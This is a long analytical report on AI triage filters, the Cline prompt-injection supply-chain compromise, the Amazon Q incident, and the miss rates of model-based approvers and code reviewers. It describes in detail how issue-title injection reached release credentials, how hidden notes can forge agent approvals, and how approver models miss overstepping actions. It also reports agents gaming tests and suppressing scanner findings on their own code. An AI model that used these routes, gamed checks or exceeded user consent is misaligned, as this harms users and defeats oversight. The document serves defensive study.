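When the Assistant classifies a finding as false, teams can have it either add a note that the finding may be safe to ignore or suppress the comment that the scanner would have posted on the pull request. If the comment is suppressed, the developer sees nothing, so the effect is much the same as closing the finding. The monitoring company Datadog has a similar filter that sorts findings into likely true and likely false positives, according to Maring and Qian's *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code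 analysis*.

The Assistant's role has grown. Semgrep's *Announcing an AI AppSec engineer that users agree with 95%* reported an initial reduction in findings of about 20 percent. *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* (Li and Jayaram, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the Assistant had triaged about 60 percent of customers' new findings that year and filtered out false positives before security teams saw them.

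Semgrep measures the accuracy of its Assistant in two ways. Users can give each suggestion a thumbs up or down, and they agree 96 percent of the time. Semgrep's security engineers also reviewed more than 2,000 findings and concluded that the Assistant was right in 96 percent of the cases where it classified a finding as a false positive.

Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with 96%* reports that researchers agreed with only about 55 percent of the Assistant's decisions in the first internal test, while user feedback suggested over 90 percent agreement. The Assistant called far fewer findings false than the researchers did, which is the safer kind of error. Still, the gap shows that user votes can overstate accuracy. Users vote after seeing the Assistant's verdict, and seeing a verdict first swayed analysts in Bono's phishing trial. Users also can't vote on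 a suppressed finding unless they look through the history.

The main risk is that the Assistant hides real flaws, and the 96 percent figure, even if accurate, does not measure what share of them it hides. Suppose a scanner produces 1,000 findings and the Assistant filters out 600. If 96 percent of those verdicts are right, it has hidden 24 real flaws. That is 8 percent of the real flaws if the scanner found 300 of them, but 24 percent if it found 100. Semgrep's published metrics do not include this share.

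### How many real flaws the filters dismiss

Three studies from 2026 do measure it. Xiong and Zhang tested AI agents on small Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a standard test for scanners, and on findings from real projects. Du and colleagues used the Tencent alarms, which concern three common types of bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers.

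| Test set | Filter and model | False reports removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark (Xiong and Zhang) | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | About 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Real Java projects (Xiong and Zhang) | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Real C and C++ projects (Xiong and Zhang) | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Tencent (Du and colleagues) | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
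| Tencent (Du and colleagues) | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |
| Android drivers (Li and colleagues) | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Android drivers (Li and colleagues) | EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

The filter that removed the most false reports from the Java projects, an agent using GPT-5, also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. With DeepSeek's model, the same agent dismissed none of the real flaws but removed only 12 of 31 false reports. A buyer who compared these filters only by false reports removed would choose the one that dismissed most of the real flaws.

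On the OWASP Benchmark, the agent's errors varied widely by type of weakness. It dismissed about 1 percent of SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker alter a database query, but 84.5 percent of flaws involving weak hashing, an outdated way of scrambling data such as passwords. Four types (weak hashing, weak encryption, mixing trusted and untrusted data, and insecure cookies) accounted for roughly 290 of the 314 dismissals. To recognise these flaws, the agent has to know which algorithms are too weak or what an attacker could do. It sometimes treated the findings as only advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. Xiong and Zhang conclude that such agents should support human decisions and not suppress warnings unconditionally.

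Their C and C++ result is much better, and it comes from code versions newer than the model's training data. This matters because *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that some earlier alarm classifiers had benefited from leaked test data. But the sample contained only 28 real flaws, so the true share of wrong dismissals could be as high as 18 percent.

The Tencent study allows a rough estimate of how much review time a filter saves for each real bug it wrongly dismisses. LLM4PFA has a language model judge whether the program can follow the path that leads to the reported bug. With Claude Opus 4, it would dismiss about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. Two rounds of human review take 20 minutes per alarm, so this would save 107 hours, or about eight hours for each bug missed. That may be acceptable for a bug that crashes an internal tool, but hardly for one that exposes customers' data. Tencent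 expects a filter to keep at least 90 percent of real bugs, and none of the four models reached that with this method. Du and colleagues therefore suggest replacing only one of the two rounds of human review.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading here too. An older model in the study, LineVul, called every alarm false and still scored 76 percent.

### Letting a program analyser decide

A reviewer who dismisses a finding has to rule out every way to trigger the bug, whereas confirming it requires only one. Li and colleagues show how easily a plausible reason for dismissal can be wrong. An Android audio driver looks safe because it rejects any count above 16 before writing to a list with 16 places. But the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative. A certain large negative value passes the check and becomes 17 when the driver copies it into a smaller variable, so the driver writes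 past the end of the list. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

EVIDENT, a system built by Li and colleagues, uses a language model only to write a short program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code. Automatic checks make sure that this program doesn't restrict the possible inputs or skip the reported path. Frama-C/Eva, a conventional static analyser, then analyses the program for all possible input values. EVIDENT dismisses the finding only if the analyser rules out the error.

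This method left 58 of the 160 false alarms for people to read, more than Codex did, but it dismissed no real bugs. When GPT-5.5 was given the analyser's results and made the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs. Telling Codex to be especially careful reduced its wrong dismissals from 18 to 11.

Zero in 40 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 9 percent, by the formula used for Vercel's reverts. The checks also can't prove that the recreated conditions are complete, and the study covers only certain bugs in device drivers. Each case takes 10 minutes of computing time and costs about 50 cents, which is cheap compared with paying a developer.

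### When a correct dismissal becomes wrong

Suppose the online shop uses a library to pack invoices into ZIP files. The library's function for unpacking ZIP files has a known flaw that lets a specially prepared file overwrite other files on the server. The shop never unpacks anything, so a filter finds no call to the function and correctly dismisses the finding as unreachable.

Eight months later, a developer adds a page where suppliers can upload ZIP files of product photos. The new code calls the unpacking function, so any supplier can now overwrite files on the server. The library's version and the advisory haven't changed, and the library was already part of the live service, so neither of GitHub's examples of a reason to reopen an alert applies. The pull request contains a few ordinary-looking lines, and a reviewer would have to know about the old finding to see the danger.

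Some of the false reports in these studies could also become true after a small change to the code or its settings. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the suspicious code cannot run because a build option is off. In another, a driver accepts at most 18 items and stores them in lists with 18 places, but two separate settings define those numbers. If someone shortened the lists to 16 places without changing the other setting, the reported flaw would become real. In Xiong and Zhang's example, changing one key would be enough to make the report true.

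In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined comments that developers had added to ten Python projects to silence a code checker. Of these comments, 50.8 percent no longer affected any warning. Among 1,537 suppressions whose history the study traced, 59 may have unintentionally hidden at least 184 later warnings. Most of these warnings probably concerned code quality rather than security, but a forgotten suppression can hide a new vulnerability in the same way.

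### Reasons, rechecks, expiry dates and limits

A record of a dismissed finding is more useful when it states the fact that the dismissal depends on, such as "nothing calls the unpacking function", because software can check that claim again. The label "false positive" alone is little help to a later reader. Tencent's developers have to write down why they consider an alarm false.

With such a record, a CI check could search every pull request for calls to the function and reopen the finding if it finds one. This would have caught the shop's upload page before the merge, although a simple search could miss an indirect call through another library. It would not have been enough to reopen the finding only when someone edits the file it refers to, because the new call was in a different file.

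An expiry date on a dismissal reopens the finding after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whether or not the code has changed. If someone adds a call that makes the code exploitable at a random point in those 90 days, it goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Rereading 1,000 dismissed findings at 10 minutes each takes about 167 hours, so a team will be tempted to leave the review to the filter that dismissed them. The filter could detect a new call, but if it analyzed the code incorrectly the first time, it may well repeat the mistake.

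A team could set limits by severity, letting software dismiss low-severity findings and requiring a person to review critical ones. But a severity rating usually describes a flaw in general, so a medium flaw in the shop's payment code may matter more than a critical one in a tool that nobody uses. Xiong and Zhang's results are a reason to set limits by type of weakness too. A team using their agent should send every weak hashing finding to a person, whatever its severity.

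### Dismissed findings and the merge gate

Many teams require a clean vulnerability scan before a change can merge. Tencent's scanner enforces this rule and checks every commit. If a dismissed finding no longer counts against the change, any person or bot that can dismiss findings can also let the change merge.

Suppose a coding agent changes the shop's search page and puts the customer's text directly into a database query. The scanner reports SQL injection and the required check fails. An AI filter wrongly classifies the text as already cleaned by other code and dismisses the finding, so the check passes. An approval agent then examines a small change with no failed checks and approves it, and auto-merge adds it to the shared code.

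As with Anthropic's layers of review, a second check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. An approval agent adds very little if it relies on the check having passed or accepts the filter's explanation.

Suppression comments let a coding agent dismiss a finding even more directly, because they are part of the code and the agent can add one in the same pull request that contains the flaw. The agent then dismisses a finding against its own work, which defeats separation of duties. StrongDM's agents found ways to pass tests without writing correct code, and an agent told to make every check pass could similarly suppress a scanner's findings instead of fixing the flaws.

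A team can let the filter hide a comment or move a finding down the list without letting it pass the check. The check then keeps failing until the author fixes the code or another person dismisses the finding. However, when nine out of ten findings are false, people would again have to read most of the findings the filter had filtered out.

As a compromise, the team could let software clear the check only for types of flaw that the filter rarely misses, or when an analyser has ruled out the error. A person would still have to review severe findings and new suppression comments. The team could also bar a pull request from automatic approval if it passed the scan only because software had dismissed a finding.

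## The Cline compromise: a triage bot open to strangers

An agent that only sorts bug reports can still create a security risk, even though it doesn't approve changes or dismiss findings. Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, let such an agent read reports from anyone with a GitHub account. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, probably with a credential they had obtained through this agent.

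Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, published his account in *Clinejection* under the name adnanthekhan. Cline's account is *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The table combines both accounts and gives times in US Pacific time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds an AI agent that triages new issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and requests |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email |
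| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working Cline credentials, and he warns Cline |
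| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 am | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Strangers could exploit the weakness for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's first report. Version 2.3.0 was then the newest release for almost eight hours. Rizwan suggests that Cline had also marked it as deprecated by 11:23, but Cline told Khan it was 11:30.

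### What the unauthorised version did

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Fewer people may have been affected, because automated build systems also download packages.

Installing the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Nothing else in the package had changed except its version number. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Cline checked its other releases from the period and found no more unauthorised ones. Its code editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

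The intruder chose a low-impact payload but could have used the same credential to deliver a trojan like the one in axios. The incident was over before the usual warnings could help, since the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) dates from 19 February, two days after the release.

### From a bug report to a publishing credential

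Cline's agent was built on Claude and started whenever someone opened an issue. The issue's title became part of the agent's prompt, so any stranger could attempt prompt injection. The agent could run commands, and in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, it followed his planted instructions every time.

Cline had limited the agent's permissions so that it could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. However, the agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later runs, with the nightly release job. GitHub gives workflows access to this cache even if they don't need it. Someone who controlled the triage job could use the cache to influence the release job, which held the publishing credentials. Those credentials were meant for test versions but could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

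The evidence that the intruder took this route is circumstantial. Khan found signs of tampering in the release job about two weeks before the bad release and calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm it. Rizwan explains how the weakness exposed the credentials but does not show how the intruder obtained one.

### The agent's part and the ordinary faults

The agent turned a stranger's sentence into commands on a build machine. Khan says that before projects used such agents, an attacker usually had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account to run commands there. Rizwan accepts that letting a language model run commands while it reads untrusted text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

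The other faults would have been dangerous even without AI. The release job trusted files that a less protected job could alter, and a credential for test versions also worked for real ones. No one answered Khan's reports for more than five weeks.

Cline's last mistake was deleting the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials on 9 February, which left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page, which did not list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. Khan passed on the anonymous warning the next day, but Cline still treated the replacement as complete. If it had tried to use the exposed token, it would have discovered the mistake a week before the release. Cline now tests credentials after revoking them.

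### Amazon Q: the same outcome without a triage agent

Seven months earlier, a stranger had put code into a release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant made by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), a person who claimed responsibility said they had opened a pull request on 13 July 2025 and obtained administrator credentials. Version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor, released on 17 July, included the prompt they had added, which was meant to make the assistant destroy data.

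AWS's build service could automatically run a contributor's code on a machine that held a credential for the repository, according to a security bulletin (AWS, 2025), so no AI agent had to read the pull request. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that the credential had inappropriate permissions. The intruder could use it to commit code, which the release process then included automatically.

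AWS says the malicious code did no damage because a syntax error stopped it from executing. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. In both accounts, AWS's controls failed to protect users, and the attacker's mistake prevented the damage. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting all versions. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and replaced it with 1.85.0.

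In both incidents, a stranger could start an automated job that had a path to a credential with power over releases. AWS's build service ran code from the stranger, while Cline's agent could act on ordinary prose. Projects have good reason to be wary of strangers' code. A new issue can also do harm if an agent with command access reads it, even though it looks harmless because it is only text.

### Which remedy would have broken which link

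Cline's agent needed to read reports, label them and reply, none of which requires general command access. Without that access, a planted instruction might still have produced a wrong label or a misleading reply, but the stranger who planted it couldn't have used the agent to reach the shared cache. Khan recommended this restriction, and Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only.

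Read access can still be dangerous if the agent can also post in public. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real GitHub workflows in test repositories and found that a credential can be left on the build machine where an agent can read it. A triage job therefore needs to limit the agent's tools and also keep credentials where it can't read them.

The component that Cline used to run Claude can restrict who starts the agent to trusted users, but Cline had set it to accept everyone. The restriction would have prevented a stranger's issue from starting the agent, but it would also have defeated much of the bot's purpose, which was to give strangers a quick first response.

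A maintainer could instead approve each run after reading the issue. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this blocks an attack only if the maintainer rejects the run, because an approved run is as exposed as it would be without the approval step. The maintainer may also miss text that the agent reads, since GitHub issues can contain text that the web page does not display.

Lists of trusted users can also be wrong. AWS recommended filtering by such a list after the Amazon Q incident. Researchers later demonstrated a misconfiguration in some of AWS's own repositories, and AWS (2026) then urged customers to check that their filters admit only the intended identities.

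**Isolation from release jobs.** If the release job had not used the shared cache, an attacker who controlled the triage agent could not have reached the publishing credentials this way. Khan also recommended publishing test versions under a separate package name, with a credential that works only for that package. Someone who stole that credential could then have published a malicious test version but not a malicious regular release. Cline has removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. The equivalent step for Amazon Q would have been to give the build service read-only access to the repository.

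Unlike the two previous remedies, isolation still works when a stranger gains full control of the agent. It makes builds somewhat slower, but this matters little for a release job that runs once a night.

**Short-lived credentials.** Cline's npm token worked until somebody revoked it, so a thief could wait before using it. Cline now publishes without a long-lived npm token, and GitHub instead certifies which workflow run is publishing. Under this system, a credential stolen in early February would have been useless by 17 February. An intruder who controls the release job while it runs could still publish, so isolation is still necessary.

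Plate adds that projects adopting the new system must disable publishing with old tokens, or a forgotten token will still work. He advises users to watch for a package that normally comes with proof of its origin but suddenly lacks it, a warning sign also present in the axios case.

Cline already required a maintainer to approve production releases. The intruder bypassed that process because npm accepted a package from anyone with the token. Approval can protect users only if there is no other way to publish, and Cline has moved closer to that by abandoning long-lived tokens.

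It might not have stopped the Amazon Q release either. The malicious code was already in the official repository, so an approver would have had to examine every change since the previous version to find it.

### How common similar workflows are

Agents of this kind are now widespread. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These files include safe configurations as well as dangerous ones.

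In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. They manually confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of the workflows (3.7 percent), in 440 repositories. In 429 cases, the outsider's text could enter through the title or body of an issue, as at Cline.

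The 3.7 percent includes workflows that never pass outsiders' text to a model. Among the 881 that appeared to do so, only 362 effectively restricted who could start them. When the researchers checked a sample of other tools' warnings, they found 13 exploitable workflows that their own tool had missed, so the true number is probably somewhat higher than 496.

Default settings seem to matter a great deal. Claude Code Action, which has a built-in restriction, appeared in 5,212 workflows but accounted for only 13 of the confirmed cases. GitHub's ai-inference, which has no such restriction, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393. The two tools do different jobs, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap. Cline's agent used Claude Code Action with the restriction turned off.

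In 393 of the study's 496 cases, the danger came only from a later script that trusted the model's answer, so making the agent read-only or taking away its tools would not fix those workflows. Wang and colleagues recommend that the script accept only answers from a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels.

A workflow can be exploitable in this sense even if it couldn't lead to a bad release. Many of the cases would let an outsider change labels or comments, and the study does not count how many of the workflows shared resources with a release job.

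Actual attacks appear rare so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own triage, review or CI agents, and about a fifth named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attackers had studied the project's workflow.

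That count leaves out attacks in visible text. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing hidden text is an easy precaution, but it would not have protected Cline, whose weakness involved the visible title of an issue.

Some projects let their agents leave each other hidden notes in public discussions. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can write a note in the same form, so an agent that doesn't check who wrote a note might accept a stranger's forged approval.

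Telling projects about these weaknesses remains difficult. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 previously unknown cases, but 102 of them were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. By publication, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

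## How reliable a model is as the approver

Cline's triage agent could run commands without asking anyone. A coding agent on a developer's own computer normally has to ask for permission first. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer these requests, and both have published error rates for these models. Approving a single command is simpler than approving a code change, because a code change can go wrong in many separate ways.

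### Approving actions while an agent works

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. It asks before doing anything else, such as connecting to the internet.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. The company warns of approval fatigue, where people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. The 93 percent doesn't prove inattention by itself, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI found clearer signs of fatigue among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python",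 which covers almost anything a program can do.

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, a model decides whether to give approval instead of the user. The table draws on Anthropic's account and OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach the model | Shell commands, web access, outside tools, new subagents, file changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, tool calls that need approval, visits to new websites |
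| What the model receives | The user's messages and the agent's bare commands | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its commands and their results |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same, or the agent asks the user |
| When the agent has to stop | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

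Suppose a developer asks Claude to tidy up an online shop's search page. In auto mode, Claude can edit the search code without review, because the edits stay inside the project and the developer can undo them. If Claude then tries to delete old branches from the shared repository, a classifier must approve the command. The classifier first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the command, it reconsiders with written reasoning, and its second answer replaces the first.

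Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also withholds command results, which are the usual source of planted instructions, so the classifier can't check whether a job the agent wants to cancel really belongs to the user. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results and can look up missing facts, but this exposes it to planted text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

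### Error rates of the two approvers

Anthropic tested its classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test set | Actions | Type of error | First answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real use | 10,000 | False positive | 8.5% | 0.4% |
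| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | False negative | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | False negative | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second answer can only overturn refusals, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR" does not give an agent permission to overwrite a branch's shared history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

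Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of OpenAI's system with 10,000 actions. Codex carries out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. Codex finds a safer way in four of the seven refused cases and asks the user in the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

In a separate test, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had also approved. It therefore rarely blocks work that users want, but this figure, like Rewind's agreement rate, doesn't measure how well it catches dangerous requests. In tests with invented dangerous actions, it refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond the agent's task and 99.3 percent of prompt injection attacks that ran code or sent out data. The second figure falls to 90.2 percent when attacks that deleted or altered data are included, although the researchers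 considered many of the extra misses minor. They do not give the number of test cases.

OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10 percent of overstepping actions, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent. But OpenAI tested on invented cases, while Anthropic used real ones. Real cases may be harder to catch, because an agent that oversteps is usually trying to help and its command looks reasonable.

Neither system reviews ordinary edits to the project. If Claude or Codex wrote a vulnerability into the search page, these approvers would not examine it, so code review would have to catch it.

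### Wrong patches that AI reviewers accept

Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects, and all passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers used stronger tests and their own checks to classify 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the whole repository and run tests, and each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

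| Model | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) | Average cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | Under 1 cent |

Even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, roughly the rate for Django patches on this benchmark, Opus at medium effort would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7 to 9.1 percent. That is a good result for nine cents, but not good enough to make the model the only check on important code.

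At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without reasoning first, and six of those approvals were wrong. It always reasoned before rejecting a patch.

The true miss rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes demand more than the original issue asked for. The researchers used a Claude model to check the 55 wrong patches for this, and it flagged 32 as possible cases. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews changes in this way, though the results don't make such tools look good.

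Opus had also probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the issue text, it reproduced 67 percent of the fixes' changed lines that were not in that text. It accepted 71 percent of wrong patches when its memory of the fix seemed to influence the review, and 46 percent otherwise. Harder patches may explain part of this difference, but the results still may not carry over to a company's private code.

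### Known vulnerabilities and false reports

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, measured only whether a model finds a vulnerability when asked to look for one. They took code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities that conventional scanners had flagged. GPT-4.1 found 46, GPT-5 found 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 45, or about 80 percent each. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found 18 of 32. These models are now more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

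The study, published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, does not give a rate of false reports. All three models reported more problems than the scanners in every file, and the researchers did not check whether the extra ones were real. For one harmless line of code that wrote a message to an error log, the models listed between two and four types of weakness. In their own summary, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers say the models may catch real problems but also raise false alarms.

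About half of the vulnerabilities were in code that developers had supplied and half in code that ChatGPT had written. With their results pooled, the three models detected 80 percent of the flaws in the developers' code and 81 percent of those in ChatGPT's, and repaired 80 percent and 74 percent respectively. With so few vulnerabilities, the gap in repairs could be chance.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested a system in which Claude models wrote code, checked it and fixed the problems they found. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15 to 22 percent of cases, so an approver should review each fix as a new change.

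### Why a good commenter can be a poor approver

OpenAI trained its code reviewer to stay silent when it is unsure. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs, and wanted it to post the comments with the highest expected value:

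value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer suspects a bug and has a 40 percent chance of being right. A correct comment would save $100, checking it costs $20, and a false alarm costs $50 in lost trust. The expected value of commenting is 0.4 × $100 − $20 − 0.6 × $50 = −$10, so the reviewer should say nothing.

It is sensible for a tool that advises a human reviewer to comment only when it is fairly confident of a bug. But if a company treats the absence of comments as approval, a change with a 40 percent chance of containing a bug can go straight into the product. A team that uses such a tool as an approver should lower the tool's threshold for raising doubts, or let it send doubtful changes to a person without posting a comment.

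OpenAI judges its reviewer partly by whether authors act on its comments, which they do in 52.7 percent of cases. But an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, and the figure leaves out bugs the reviewer never mentioned. According to a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a review comment was correct.

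### When the author and the reviewer miss the same flaw

A reviewer is useful only if it catches flaws that the author missed. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a certain kind of flaw with probability p = 0.3. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

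Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same flaws. With r = 0.5, the result is

0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

Out of 1,000 such flaws, 195 would get past both, instead of the 90 expected if their misses were independent. The reviewer misses 65 percent of the flaws that the author missed (0.195 / 0.3), but only 30 percent of flaws overall. Testing the reviewer on a general collection of bugs would therefore overstate how well it catches this author's mistakes. The earlier calculation for Anthropic's layers of review also depended on independence.

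This means that a weaker reviewer can sometimes be the better choice. If the two miss rates differ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where q is the reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer that misses 40 percent of flaws but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the author gives 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.224, or about 16.5 percent. That is better than the 19.5 percent from the stronger but more similar reviewer.

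Belozerov and colleagues list each model's result for every vulnerability, so the correlations between their three reviewers can be worked out.

| Pair of models | Misses of each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 10 and 12 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 and 11 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 and 11 | 7 | 2.4 | 0.51 |

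All three models missed the same six of the 56 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed about 0.4 of the same vulnerabilities on average. The two OpenAI models were not clearly more alike in what they missed than the pairs from different companies. Some flaws are hard to find, so even reviewers with nothing in common will miss many of the same ones. But the sample is small, and some code snippets look like near-copies of each other, which would exaggerate the correlations.

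Adding a model from a second provider still helped in this data. Claude Opus 4.1 found five of the 12 vulnerabilities that GPT-5 missed. It would have found nine or ten if the two models' misses had been independent.

### Does a fresh context or a different model help?

AI agents already review a lot of AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 public pull requests in which an AI product had written the change and at least one had reviewed it. The same product did both in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed the change in 45,269, with some pull requests counted in both groups. For three of the four products that the study could compare, reviews of a product's own code contained 58 to 65 percent more comments on average than reviews of another product's code. This gives no sign that the products review their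 own code less strictly, but a small number of pull requests with many comments caused most of the difference. The study also did not measure how many bugs the reviews caught.

Asking the same model again with the same information often adds little. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, repeated verdicts by Claude models matched the most common answer about 81 percent of the time. Having copies of one model vote, as Anthropic does to filter review comments, can reduce random variation but won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

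**A fresh context** means the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the author wrote the change. This should help when the author misunderstood something or talked itself into a bad decision. The best evidence comes from auto mode, where Anthropic found that giving the classifier the agent's messages and command results made it worse at recognising when the agent overstepped. But that test concerned single commands, used few examples and changed two kinds of information at once. A fresh context also can't make up for missing knowledge, so a model that doesn't know an encryption method is unsafe will probably still miss the problem.

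**Another model from the same provider** may share more of the authoring model's training. After their main test, Shen and colleagues gave their three Claude models three more patches, two of them wrong. Each model approved both wrong patches at every effort setting. If the nine reviews of each patch were independent, all nine would approve a given wrong patch less than 1 percent of the time at the miss rates in the table above. Two patches are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that switching from Opus to Sonnet or Haiku does not guarantee an independent review.

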